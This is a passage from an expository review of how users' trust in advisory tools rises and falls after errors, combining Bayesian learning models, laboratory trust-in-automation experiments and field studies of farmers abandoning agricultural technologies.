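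In *Learning About a New Technology*, Conley and Udry (2008) studied who learns from whom. They followed 180 households in three villages in southern Ghana from 1996 to 1998, while farmers were switching from maize and cassava to pineapple for export. Pineapple needs far more fertilizer, and the farmers disagreed about how much. The researchers asked each farmer whether he had ever gone to any of seven others, picked at random from the same village, for advice about his farm. Two farmers counted as "information neighbours" if either said he had gone to the other for advice. The median farmer had two such neighbours.

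Neighbouring farmers may change their fertilizer use together because they share rain and pests. Conley and Udry therefore compared each pineapple harvest with others grown nearby at about the same time with similar fertilizer use. They counted a harvest that earned more than those as good news about that amount of fertilizer, and one that earned less as bad news. They then checked whether a farmer who had received this news changed his own fertilizer use at his next planting, after allowing for what farmers with nearby plots were using.

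When the share of bad news about a farmer's current amount of fertilizer in the information he received rose by one standard deviation, the estimated chance that he would start or stop using fertilizer rose by 59 percentage points, from a typical 13%. Good news had no clear effect on whether he changed, but farmers tended to move towards a different amount when a neighbour did unusually well with it. Only those who had recently taken up pineapple responded this way. The Beta model would predict this, because a new result changes a belief less when the belief already rests on many results. Farmers also paid more attention to results from experienced growers and from people about as wealthy as themselves.

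The Ghanaian evidence comes from only 107 changes in fertilizer use by 47 farmers, all of whom had already chosen to grow pineapple and may have been unusually willing to learn from others. Conley and Udry also cite a randomized study in Western Kenya, where neither neighbours' results nor farmers' own had much influence on decisions about fertilizer. Still, the Ghanaian study shows that a farmer can turn against a practice because it failed on someone else's land. Operators could give up on an advisory tool for the same reason, before it had given them any wrong advice.

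Neighbours' results can also mislead. Sadoulet explains that they give a farmer more evidence, but if his soil differs from theirs in ways he can't see, his estimate will be off, and watching them for more seasons won't correct it.

Reliance also depends on whether an operator sees her neighbours' results or only what they do. When the users in Biswas's simulation learned from one another's results, their opinions converged, but average over-reliance stayed at about 0.30 on an index that weights unchecked use by how wrong the answer was. When users also saw others accepting answers unchecked, and this made them more inclined to do the same, the index rose to about 0.51. That rise follows from an assumption about how people copy one another, and Biswas offers it as a hypothesis to test. On a farm, the equivalent would be seeing everyone in the village spray on the app's advice and never hearing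 how the crops turned out.

### Thirty-three outcomes

Two failures were enough to make the maize farmer quit, but two outcomes are nowhere near enough to tell a good tool from a mediocre one. Suppose she wants to know whether an app is right 80% of the time or only 60%. She is willing to run a 5% risk of mistaking a 60% app for an 80% one, and wants an 80% chance of recognising an 80% app when she has one. The standard formula for the number of outcomes she needs is

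n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.8 − 0.6)]² ≈ 32.6

The figures 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the bell curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. She needs 33 outcomes, and should decide that she has the better app if at least 25 are right.

An operator who gets daily forecasts sees 33 outcomes in about a month. If she can judge a recommendation only at harvest, she needs 33 seasons to see as many. With two information neighbours following the same kind of advice, she would see three results a season and need 11 seasons. These figures hold only if each result shows clearly whether the advice was right, and a single harvest rarely shows that.

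The outcomes also have to be independent, so neighbours' results are more help in judging some tools than others. If thirty farmers in a district plant by the same seasonal forecast and the rains fail, they have seen only one wrong forecast. Comparing results is much more useful when the advice is specific to each farmer's field. Advisers who collect results from many farms face the same limit.

### Where people depart from the model

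Studies of trust in automation regularly find that a failure lowers trust more than a success raises it. In driving research, *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021) describes participants whose trust fell drastically once they saw that the automation was imperfect, and then recovered by less than it had first risen. The Beta model produces the same pattern while giving every outcome equal weight, so the pattern does not by itself show that people give failures too much weight. For an operator who starts at Beta(3, 1), a success raises the estimate by 5 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 15, because the operator expected a success and learns more from a surprise.

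To show that people overweight failures, researchers have to estimate the weights of successes and failures separately. Guo and Yang did this in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), using data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones while an imperfect detector warned them of threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang fitted a Beta model to each person, in which a success adds one amount to the parameter a and a failure adds another amount to the parameter b. For most people, the amount for a failure was larger. Some participants didn't fit the pattern well, and Guo and Yang divided the group into Bayesian decision makers, "oscillators" and "disbelievers".

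Overweighting failures makes an operator much more likely to quit after early ones. If the maize farmer counts each failure twice, one wrong forecast at the start lowers her estimate of the tool's accuracy from 3/4 to 3/6, and she quits at once. Overweighting also distorts her long-run estimate. Someone who counts each failure k times will eventually rate a tool of accuracy r at r/(r + k(1 − r)). For a tool that is right 80% of the time, that is 67% if k is 2 and 50% if k is 4. If k is above about 3.3, she will eventually give up this tool even if it starts well and would have paid off. Her quitting level of 0.55 already allows for the cost of failures, so giving them extra weight because they are expensive would count that cost twice.

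Other evidence suggests that trust can be slow to change. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people's general readiness to trust automation still helped predict their trust in a particular system after 40 trials with it, although the system's reliability mattered too. In the Beta(3, 1) model, the starting belief would have only 4/44 of the weight by then. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) examined cases where an AI recommendation contradicted something a participant was nearly certain of and the participant barely moved towards it, which suggests that they thought the AI had made an obvious mistake. On the next task, participants moved towards the AI's recommendation by only about 0.7 percentage points less than otherwise, after adjustment for differences between people and rounds.

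*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on inertia. The researchers reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people did ten trials each of grammar, travel-planning and image-question tasks. In each trial, participants saw an AI's answer, chose whether to use it, learned whether it was correct, and then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right in future. The researchers compared these 7,200 ratings with a Beta model like the maize farmer's. The original experimenters had measured how firmly participants held their first opinion by asking how they would rate the AI after one success or one failure. For example, someone whose rating would drop from 75% to 60% after one failure has a starting belief with the weight of four outcomes, or Beta(3, 1).

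On average, people's reports moved about half as far as the model predicted (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would match it). This average combines the 67.3% of reports that did not move at all with the rest, which had a slope of 0.949, close to the model, so it need not mean that people in general learn slowly. Reports were more likely to move when the outcome was further from what the person had expected. The higher slope partly reflects selection, because looking only at reports that moved is bound to make people seem more responsive, and the researchers do not treat it as proof that anyone learns by Bayes' rule.

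An unchanged report doesn't prove that the person learned nothing. They may have shifted their belief by a point or two without bothering to move the slider, or they may think in round numbers. Still, people whose reports never changed had not simply seen less surprising results than others. Their stated beliefs were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points both before and after the tasks, while everyone else's average error fell from 30.5 to 21.1 points.

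The difference between slow and occasional learning matters for predicting who quits. Suppose two operators both start at Beta(3, 1) and each see two failures. One ignores the failures and stays, while the other counts both in full and quits. Their average looks like a single operator who counts each failure as half and ends with an estimate of 3/5, or 60%. A forecast based on that average would predict that both stay.

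The experiment also left out the hot stove effect. Participants learned whether the AI was right even when they had declined its answer, and nobody could quit before the ten trials ended. An operator who ignores her cow-collar alerts, or deletes the app, has to make an extra effort to get the same information.

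## Experiments on errors that come early and errors that come late

The maize farmer in the Beta model is free to quit, and does so after two early failures. If she had to keep using the app, the order of its successes and failures would not affect her final opinion, which depends only on how many there were of each. Experimenters test whether order matters to real people by giving everyone the same tool with the same number of errors, placed near the start for some and near the end for others. Participants normally stay until the last task. Psychologists call it a primacy effect if early experiences influence the result more, and a recency effect if late ones do.

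What an experimenter finds depends partly on when she measures. Suppose a participant who starts at Beta(3, 1) sees 14 pieces of advice, one of them wrong, and gives every outcome equal weight:

| Estimated accuracy | Error comes first | Error comes last |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the error | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Just after the error | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| Average over all 14 outcomes | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| At the end | 0.89 | 0.89 |

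The early error lowers her estimate by 15 percentage points and the late one by only 5. Her average estimate over the session is also lower if the error comes first. But she has no bias towards early experience, and her final estimate is the same either way. A larger drop after an early error is therefore what we should expect from sensible learning. Only a difference that persists to the end of the session would be evidence that order itself matters.

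### Early errors and what people do next

Kim, Yang and Zhang compared early and late errors in *When Algorithms Err* (2023), using two laboratory experiments that measured how much people relied on a predictive algorithm after it made a substantial error. An error at the start of use caused a substantial, lasting drop in reliance, while an error after extended use caused a smaller, temporary one. The lasting drop is the more informative result, because the reliance of the participant in the table would have recovered as correct predictions accumulated.

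The timing of the error no longer had a significant effect when people had more control over how they used the algorithm's predictions. People who can adjust how much they depend on an AI system also report being more satisfied with it and more willing to rely on it, according to Indiana University's *Reducing Polarization through Generative AI*, which summarises Kim's work. This exception to the timing effect may matter more for farms than the effect itself, because an advisory tool leaves the action to the operator.

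People can still misjudge an algorithm when they control the final decision. In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao let participants set their own final forecast of a stock price after seeing an algorithm's forecast. Among participants with little experience of the task, average reliance on a good algorithm did not differ significantly from average reliance on a poor one. Some users who seem to forgive an early error may instead be paying little attention to how good the tool is.

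In a second experiment, reported in *The Trust Recovery Journey* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024), 208 people evaluated 14 legal cases, each time before and after receiving advice from an algorithm. Their self-reported trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, but soon recovered. Their reliance on the advice fell significantly only after the early error, and it recovered too. Kahr and colleagues conclude that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake, which is consistent with the table.

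Trust in a language model can recover in a similar way. In *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations*, 68 people read a model's answers to 20 trivia questions, and the third answer always contained an error. Trust dropped immediately and then recovered along a logarithmic curve, quickly at first and more slowly later. The researchers tried showing confidence scores, explaining what the system could do, and letting users give feedback, but recovery did not differ among the three. The experiment did not include a late error for comparison.

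Trust can also recover when the tool has not improved. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), people's ratings of a robot that helped with bathing fell when it began making errors, then returned almost to the starting level while the errors continued. The researchers could not identify the cause, but they suggest that people may not have thought the errors were severe. A farm operator may likewise regain confidence in an app after a bad week without having seen it improve.

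### Late errors and the final impression

Other experimenters found that errors near the end reduce trust. Wang, Lu and colleagues had people work with an automatic system on CAPTCHAs, the distorted characters that websites use to tell people from programs. Some participants met a run of consecutive errors early, midway or late in the task, and others met no such run. Trust was significantly lower with a late run than with no run, even when the system's average reliability was the same. Wang and colleagues explain this by the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. However, their comparison does not show that a late run reduces trust more than an early one.

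In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied the severity of the error as well as its position. Their 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or moderators protecting children on social media. Each person viewed 14 images, with an AI classifier's verdict on each, in about 14 minutes. The classifier either made no errors or raised one false alarm, which came on the first image, the last image or a random one. A separate group of 117 people had already sorted the possible false alarms into severe and mild.

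Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 after seeing all the images. The average was 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last, so position alone made little difference. Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when the error on the last image was severe, compared with 3.35 when it was mild. In the military role, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points relative to the same role without errors. Among the moderators, no such difference was statistically significant.

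Freel and colleagues attribute the pattern to recency, but their evidence for that is weak. They list significant differences between a severe final error and either a mild error or no error, but not between a severe error on the first image and a severe error on the last, which is the comparison that would isolate timing. Their strict correction for multiple comparisons may have hidden a real difference. Participants' comments support the idea that an early error leaves time for trust to recover. One, whose classifier got the first image wrong, wrote that it went from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool." Others, particularly in the military role, remained wary after a severe first error however well the classifier did afterwards.

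Experiments with robots also conflict, as Freel and colleagues recount. In one, people trusted a robot less after the session if it had failed at the end of its task than if it had failed early or midway. In another, by Rossi and colleagues, severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end.

In *When the AI is wrong*, Mesters tested whether the timing of an AI's errors affected how much people trusted it and how closely they followed its estimates. Participants in a simulated chemical plant estimated what percentage of an image consisted of orange pixels, which represented a reactive substance. They then saw the AI's estimate and could revise their own. One in ten of the AI's recommendations was faulty. Among the 197 people in the final sample, those who saw early errors found the AI significantly more trustworthy than those who saw late errors, the reverse of what Mesters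 had predicted. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how closely they followed its estimates. Mesters suggests that most participants may not have noticed the errors, although the difference in trust implies that some did.

### The price of a good start

Early successes with a tool might make people careless, just as early errors may put them off it. Some of the researchers from the insect-label experiment later tested this with a task that people could get wrong. Nourani, Roy and colleagues, in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), asked 110 university students to check whether kitchen staff had followed a set of rules, such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students had 30 cooking videos and a tool that used a real AI model to search them for actions and objects. The model was good at recognising some things, including carrots,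 and poor at others, including pineapples. Four rules depended on its strengths and four on its weaknesses. Everyone checked all eight rules in about 20 minutes, but some students saw the model's strengths first and others saw its weaknesses first.

Students who began with the tool's weaknesses made significantly fewer errors in judging the rules. The order had a moderate effect, accounting for about 6% of the variation in errors after allowing for the other factors. But these students also underestimated how well the tool recognised the things it was good at, and they were less confident in their estimates. Nourani and colleagues attribute the additional errors among students who began with the tool's strengths to over-reliance, partly because this group reported using its explanations more. This explanation is plausible but not certain, because they did not count how often each student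 accepted a wrong search result.

About half the students saw explanations of why the tool had matched a video to a search, and these did not significantly reduce their errors. The explanations also did not help students predict what the tool would do with new images. Students who had seen them predicted correctly 59.9% of the time and the others 60.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The explanations did make students more confident in these predictions. A chatbot that gives reasons for a spraying plan could have a similar effect on an operator whose first few questions happened to be ones it answers well.

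In *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021) recorded which suggestions people accepted in three sessions spread over a week. In each session, 201 people did two tasks, both of which involved finding the one house out of twelve that met a customer's requirements. They earned £0.25 for each correct answer. They could search by hand or ask an intelligent system for a suggestion, which they could check before submitting. Within a session, the system's suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, and eight groups covered every possible order of good and bad sessions.

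Combining their figures for the second session according to how the first had gone gives:

| Behaviour in the second session | After a bad first session | After a good first session |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the system for a suggestion | 57% | 76% |
| Submitted the suggestion when it was right | 57% | 60% |
| Submitted the suggestion when it was wrong | 8% | 36% |

The last two rows count only the tasks on which people asked for a suggestion. On those tasks, over-reliance was more than four times as high after a good start (27 cases out of 75) as after a bad one (4 out of 52), though these counts are small and include many people twice. Under-reliance was about the same, at 40% and 43%. A bad start mainly made people less likely to ask. Some of the difference in asking may be chance, because 66% of one group and 71% of the other had asked on the first task, before seeing any advice.

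Participants could check a suggested house against the requirements with a click, which probably helped those who had seen errors follow correct advice without accepting much wrong advice.

Tolmeijer and colleagues emphasise trust. People whose only good session came first reported significantly higher average trust over the week than people whose only good session came last. They take this as evidence that first impressions matter, and cite an earlier robot experiment by Desai and colleagues in which early unreliability also had more effect. Averaging makes the result less conclusive. If the Beta(3, 1) learner counts each session as one outcome, the average is 0.68 with the good session first and 0.56 with it last, although the final value is 0.57 in both cases.

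A bad first session did not settle people's trust permanently either. When the next two sessions were good, trust rose in each of them. When all three sessions were bad, 54% of people asked for a suggestion on the first task and 29% still did on the last, although the system had never been right.

### A malfunction at work and a count of errors

People who depend on a tool for their job may react differently from people recruited for a study. In *The Impact of Algorithm Dysfunction on Human-algorithm Collaboration*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied a temporary algorithm malfunction in a field experiment in the logistics industry. The malfunction reduced workers' reliance on the algorithm and their performance with it, and some of the damage remained after the algorithm was working normally again.

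The workers already had a settled level of reliance when the malfunction came, so it counts as a late error in the order experiments' terms. Kim, Yang and Zhang's findings suggest that the effect would be brief, but they studied a single substantial error, and a malfunction can involve many wrong recommendations in a row. The lasting drop also had some benefit, because the workers who had relied on the algorithm most became less over-reliant and put more effort into evaluating and improving its recommendations. A full recovery might have returned them to careless use.

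The number of errors also matters, though perhaps less than it should. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. The experimenters drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool, so it was best for participants to bid exactly what they thought the chance was worth.

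The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. A risk-neutral participant who estimated the chance of winning from the ten attempts alone would have lowered her bid by $0.10 for every two additional errors, because they cut the chance of winning $0.50 by 20 percentage points. A learner with a Beta(3, 1) prior would have lowered it by about $0.07. The actual reductions were about $0.03 and $0.02. Participants responded in the right direction but weakly, much as the average participant did in the data Biswas and colleagues reanalysed.

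Anthis and colleagues had expected failures on simple diagrams to discourage people more than failures on complicated ones. The average bids were $0.23 and $0.25, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a follow-up analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complicated ones. This group may resemble many farm operators more closely than the full sample does. The experiment provides little evidence about timing. Half the participants saw the diagrams roughly from easiest to hardest and half in reverse, so the errors on simple diagrams came early for some people and late for others.

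### Why the results disagree

Sorting the order experiments by what they measured removes some of the conflict:

| Experiment | Measure | Timing that did more harm |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yang and Zhang | Reliance | Early, unless users had more control |
| Kahr and colleagues | Reliance | Early, followed by recovery |
| Mesters | Reliance | No significant difference |
| Kahr and colleagues | Trust during the task | Early, with slower recovery |
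| Mesters | Trust | Late |
| Freel and colleagues | Trust at the end | Late, if the error was severe |
| Wang and colleagues | Trust | Late |

Researchers who followed people through the task mostly found that early errors did more harm than late ones. A learner who weighs early and late errors equally would show the same pattern. Ratings taken at the end measure something different, because participants who saw the error first have since watched a string of successes, while those who saw it last rate the tool moments after it failed. A low rating from the second group may reflect a lasting recency effect or irritation that would have faded by the next day. Asking both groups again a week later would help separate the two explanations.

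Errors can affect trust and reliance differently. Kahr and colleagues found that trust fell after a late error but reliance did not fall significantly. People may therefore complain about a tool after a late error but continue to use it. Biswas and colleagues note that researchers still have no agreed way to measure appropriate reliance over repeated use.

Severity explains some of the remaining disagreement. In the experiment by Freel and colleagues, a mild error on the last image did no visible harm, while a severe one did. Kim, Yang and Zhang studied a substantial error and found lasting damage, whereas Kahr and colleagues studied errors they call incidental and found recovery. This comparison is only suggestive because the experiments also differed in task and design. Errors can vary far more in severity on a farm than in a laboratory, and experiments with pictures or trivia are a better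 guide to how a farmer responds to a false alarm about a cow than to a wrong forecast that causes her to lose her seedlings.

Recovery also requires people to see that the tool is doing well. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust grew over time when people could see that the AI was accurate. If they trusted it on a task where it did worse than they would have, their trust dropped on the next task and their own errors increased. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues changed the reliability of an automated adviser over 300 rounds of a task identifying the dominant colour. Dalhousie University's *Most People Don't Trust Automation*, which appears to describe the same research, reports that users did not regain trust as the system improved. The researchers had not told users how well it was performing, so users could only have known it was improving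 by checking for themselves.

Session length also affects the results. In a short session, few successes follow an early error, so the experimenter may conclude that the drop in reliance is lasting when reliance would soon have recovered. Long sessions can overstate recovery, because people who would otherwise have given up on the tool still have to finish the task.

### From one sitting to a season

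Many of these experiments take less than an hour, but recovery depends on how many outcomes a person sees. After one failure at the start, the Beta(3, 1) learner needs three successes in a row to return to her original estimate of 75%, or six if she counts each failure twice. Kahr and colleagues gave their participants 14 cases, equivalent to two weeks of daily forecasts or 14 years of seasonal ones. Laboratory findings about recovery are therefore most useful for tools that give frequent advice whose results are easy to see.

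Most participants in these experiments could not quit, so those who lost trust in an adviser kept seeing its advice, and some regained trust because of it. The house-search experiment was closer to farm conditions because people could choose not to consult the system, and they consulted it less after a bad start. But Tolmeijer and colleagues paid people a bonus for returning, and 17% of those who attended the first session still missed the second. They analysed only people who completed all three sessions.

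Longer studies suggest that first impressions fade but can still do harm. Kahr's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), includes a delivery-planning experiment with four sessions over two weeks, and interviews with logistics professionals who had used an AI planning tool for several years. Some early experiences anchored people's behaviour and led to temporary over-reliance or under-reliance. People tolerated a system's errors more as they became familiar with it, which Kahr warns may not always be appropriate. Wu showed this kind of tolerance after months of sound advice from his chatbot.

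People also differ widely in how much they say a chatbot's failures reduced their trust. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked users about false statements that chatbots had presented as fact. Of those users, 49% said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group probably lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example and learned that such errors occur. These answers are recollections and opinions, so they do not show how many people stopped using a chatbot or began checking its answers.

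The first and last pieces of advice in a growing season also concern different decisions. An error in the planting forecast comes early and can ruin the whole crop, while an error in advice on when to sell comes late and may lower the price by a few percent. Researchers can move the same error from the first task to the last in an experiment, but on a farm timing and severity change together. A farmer who stops using the advice after a failed planting may therefore be reacting to the size of the loss, not to how early it came.

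## Why farmers give up technologies they had adopted

Farmers who adopt a new seed or growing method can drop it whenever they like, and many do. Participants in most of the order experiments did not have that freedom. Most studies of these farmers do not involve advisory tools, but they do cover real losses over whole seasons. The relevant facts in each case are how many farmers quit, how long they had used the technology, and whether a bad early result was the reason.

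### Burned crops and dry years

Most farmers who gave up chemical fertilizer in the Tigray region of northern Ethiopia blamed a failed crop, according to a survey of 597 households with 1,344 plots in *Disadoption, Substitutability, and Complementarity of Agricultural Technologies* (Hassen, 2015). The farmers were using fertilizer on 53% of the plots and had stopped using it on another 32%, so they had given it up on about 38% of the plots where they had ever used it (32 of every 85). The equivalent figure for improved seed is 32%.

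Among farmers who had stopped using fertilizer, 75% said their crop had burned or yielded little in an earlier trial because rain was short. Fertilizer can kill seedlings in dry soil. Among those who had stopped using improved seed, only 22% blamed a failed trial, while 32% said the seed made little difference to their yield or income.

On average, farmers had used fertilizer on a plot for five years before stopping, and improved seed for three and a half, so these failures did not necessarily come early. Some farmers may have quit after a single season, but the averages suggest that many had results from several seasons to judge by.

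The farmers also seem to have quit selectively. They had stopped using fertilizer on 42% of the plots without manure but only 2% of the plots with it. They had tried fertilizer on fewer of the manured plots, but they stopped on only about 5% of those where they had tried it. Manure makes soil less acidic and helps it hold water, which lowers the risk of burning. Extension workers had recommended the same fertilizer for every soil without testing the soils. A farmer who drops such advice on the plots where it fails and follows it on the others comes close to appropriate reliance. Hassen warns that these results are correlations, and households that use manure may differ from others in ways that also affect how long they keep using fertilizer.

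Dry weather also hurt New Rice for Africa (NERICA), a group of high-yielding varieties that reached Ugandan farmers in 2002. *An Inquiry into Constraints on a Green Revolution in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Kijima, Otsuka and Sserunkuuma, 2011) found that more than half of the farmers who had adopted it by 2004 had abandoned it by 2006. More than half of adopters in Benin also quit after two years, according to *Agricultural Technology Disadoption* (Odeniyi, Robinson and Srinivasan, 2018).

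Ugandan farmers who adopted NERICA rice quit early. In *Determinants of NERICA Adoption in Uganda Based on Duration Analysis*, Fujiie, Maruyama and colleagues (2010) used interviews to study how long farmers kept growing the rice. Drought and a long journey to the nearest rice mill shortened that time, while belonging to a farmers' group lengthened it.

Drought may have made farmers quit by showing them that another crop coped better. Kijima and colleagues attribute the widespread abandonment of NERICA rice to its low profits compared with other crops in areas where rainfall varied. In Rogers's terms, that is replacement as much as disenchantment. NERICA was also less profitable for farmers who planted seed from their own harvests, which the researchers take as a sign that farmers lacked information on how to produce the rice. Some may have rejected the variety because their home-grown seed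 was poor, much as Tanzanian farmers blamed good fertilizer for bad harvests.

### A rice method that worked

Many farmers gave up the System of Rice Intensification (SRI) despite its high yields. Farmers using SRI transplant very young rice seedlings, space them widely, weed early and often, and let the field dry out from time to time instead of keeping it flooded. They need no new seed or chemicals. *The Complex Dynamics of Smallholder Technology Adoption* (Moser and Barrett, 2003) cites three studies in Madagascar that measured average yields of more than 6 tonnes per hectare with SRI, compared with about 2 to 3.4 tonnes with traditional methods.

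Moser and Barrett found that only 25% of households in five Malagasy villages had tried the System of Rice Intensification (SRI), and only 15% were still using it in 2000, so 40% of those who tried it had quit. That share ranged from 19% in one village to 100% in another, although an organisation promoting SRI had worked in all five.

SRI takes 19% to 54% more labour than traditional methods, mostly for weeding. Poorer households run out of rice while the next crop is growing, and their members then work in other people's fields to earn money for food. This leaves them little time for extra weeding at home, however much it would increase the harvest months later. Moser and Barrett found that this seasonal shortage of cash discouraged poorer farmers from adopting SRI, and it probably made continuing hard too. Farmers also described a first attempt as a potentially costly experiment. The researchers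 did not collect yield data, so they could not compare farmers whose first harvest was poor with those whose first harvest was good.

An Indian case shows even more clearly that farmers may give up a technology that works. For *Why Do Farmers Disadopt Successful Innovations?*, Taylor and Bhasme (2024) interviewed 43 farmers in Telangana two years after a government programme that had trained them in the System of Rice Intensification (SRI) ended. More than 95% said their yields had risen during the programme, typically by 10–25%, and all said they had used less water. None was still using the method, and only about 20% would consider using it again.

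Labour was again part of the reason. SRI seedlings need transplanting at a precise time, and farmers with little land often had to wait for the groups of women who did this work for hire. Women had also always weeded by hand, but SRI required a mechanical weeder, and operating machines was considered men's work. In some villages, many men said that more rice and less pumping did not make up for the extra drudgery.

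Many farmers also feared letting their fields dry out. Wells in the area often failed, and power cuts could stop the pumps for long periods. Suppose SRI raises the harvest by a share g, but there is a probability q that the pump fails at the wrong moment and the whole crop dies, while a flooded field would survive. The farmer breaks even when

(1 + g)(1 − q) = 1, or q = g/(1 + g)

For gains of 10% to 25%, the break-even risk is between 9% and 20%. A farmer who expects to lose one crop in four this way is better off without SRI, even before counting the extra work. She can conclude this without ever having lost a crop. Many farmers compromised by keeping an inch of water in the field, and local organisations were teaching this version by the end of the programme, but farmers abandoned it too.

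### When the free inputs end

Some farmers quit when a project stops paying for seed and fertilizer. Chinseu, Dougill and Stringer (2019), in *Why do smallholder farmers dis-adopt conservation agriculture?*, surveyed 300 farmers in Malawi and held eight group discussions. Conservation agriculture means disturbing the soil as little as possible, keeping it covered, and growing different crops together or in rotation. In their first year, 64% of the farmers received grants of inputs such as fertilizer, herbicide and hybrid seed. From the second year on, only 13% did, and most of those were lead farmers who ran demonstration plots.

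The method had also disappointed many of them. Promoters had promised higher yields for less work, but farmers described weeds that survived the herbicide, maize that struggled to emerge through thick mulch, and hunters who set fire to the mulch to catch mice. Most (72%) said they needed a lot of practical guidance, but extension workers never visited 18% of them and visited another 22% only once in the season. Some farmers switched to livestock or cassava, which paid off sooner.

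Early failures may have put some Malawian farmers off conservation agriculture, but Chinseu and colleagues could not have found those who gave up after a bad first season, because they surveyed only people who had practised it for at least two years. One woman who had quit recalled that only a handful of her maize plants came up, but this was in her third year. The researchers had also agreed to recruit equal numbers of current and former users, because promoters feared that research on quitting would cost them donor funding, so the sample cannot show how common quitting was.

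Free inputs helped NERICA rice spread too. Kijima and Sserunkuuma found in *The adoption of NERICA rice varieties at the initial stage* that wealth made no difference to who adopted it in Uganda, probably because the government gave the seed away or supplied it on credit. In Nigeria, subsidies covered as much as the full cost of seed, fertilizer and chemicals. Odeniyi and colleagues found that the rice became less profitable to grow once the subsidies ended, and that it needed a lot of labour and attracted birds.

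Farmers will not keep using a product once they have to buy it if they cannot see its benefit. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Different Types of Seeds and Crop Insurance* describes a seed variety in Kenya that yielded more than the common ones when farmers managed it themselves. It was supposed to tolerate drought, but under severe drought it looked much like the others. Farmers who received free trial packs did not think it was more tolerant and tended to plant it only while they were still getting free packs.

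Farmers may give up a technology even when they recognise its benefits. Richter and Fasse (2025), in *Beyond adoption*, spoke to farmers in three Tanzanian villages where a research project had introduced rainwater harvesting, kitchen gardens and improved stoves. Their preliminary results suggest that custom and other people's opinions could outweigh the acknowledged benefits, particularly after the project had ended.

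American cotton growers have given up technology much less often. In *Motivation for Technology Adoption and Its Impact on Abandonment*, Uematsu, Mishra and colleagues (2010) analysed a survey of growers in southern states about precision farming. This method uses detailed measurements of a field to treat each part of it differently. Of 190 growers who had adopted at least one precision farming technology, only 21 (11%) had dropped any. The researchers take this as a sign that most growers benefited. But only 12.5% of the growers sent the questionnaire returned it, and those who had lost interest in precision farming may have been less likely to reply.

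| Technology and place | Share that quit | When they quit | Evidence that a bad early result was the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fertilizer, Ethiopia | 38% of plots that had used it | After 5 years on average | 75% of quitters blamed a failed trial, at an unknown date |
| Improved seed, Ethiopia | 32% of plots that had used it | After 3.5 years on average | 22% of quitters blamed a failed trial, at an unknown date |
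| NERICA rice, Uganda | More than half of adopters | Within 2 years | Drought shortened use |
| SRI, Madagascar | 40% of households that tried it | By 2000 | None |
| SRI, Telangana | All 43 farmers interviewed | Within 2 years of the programme's end | Over 95% reported higher yields |
| Conservation agriculture, Malawi | Unknown | After at least 2 years | Survey left out the earliest quitters |
| Precision farming, US cotton | 11% of adopters dropped at least one technology | Unknown | None |

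These rates are not directly comparable, because the Ethiopian figures count plots and the American one includes growers who dropped one technology but kept several others. Still, apart from Ethiopian fertilizer, farmers' main complaints were usually about labour, money or risk. Nearly all adopters could give up a technology even when it did what its promoters claimed.

### Trials that projects count as adoptions

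Much of this quitting may not be a failure. In *‘Disadoption’ after a project ends*, on his blog Pannell Discussions, the Australian economist David Pannell argues that farmers who join a temporary project are trying a practice out rather than adopting it, and that the project helps them make a better-informed decision. A farmer who then stops has tested the practice on her own land and concluded that it does not suit her, which is much stronger evidence against it than if nobody had ever tried it. Australia's national salinity programme paid some farmers several times to plant perennial pasture, and they gave it up each time. Pannell thinks that promoters should then spend the money elsewhere unless something relevant has changed.

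*Social inclusion increases with time for zero-tillage wheat* points out that a researcher who surveys farmers only once may count them as adopters when they are only testing a practice and may soon stop. If half of them have stopped by the next survey, the researcher will report mass abandonment, although the farmers may have done what they planned.

Pannell's argument fits Telangana well, where farmers knew what SRI could do and had good reasons to stop. It is less convincing when farmers can learn little from a trial, as is often true of one or two harvests. The yield benefits of conservation agriculture tend to build up gradually, and Chinseu and colleagues note that many projects withdrew their support before farmers could see these benefits. The Ugandan farmers who planted poor home-grown seed may not have given NERICA a fair test either. Quitting can also be right for a household because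 of a problem that others could fix, such as a lack of credit in the hungry months.

Users can also stop because a tool has taught them what they needed. In the 1980s, a computer program called SIRATAC advised Australian cotton growers whether to spray, based on counts of the insects in a field. Some growers learned how many insects justified spraying and then managed without the program. Developers later built many more decision-support programs for Australian farmers, but most attracted few regular users. Some people stopped because they found the programs too much trouble, but user counts don't show how many left for that reason and how many had learned what they needed.

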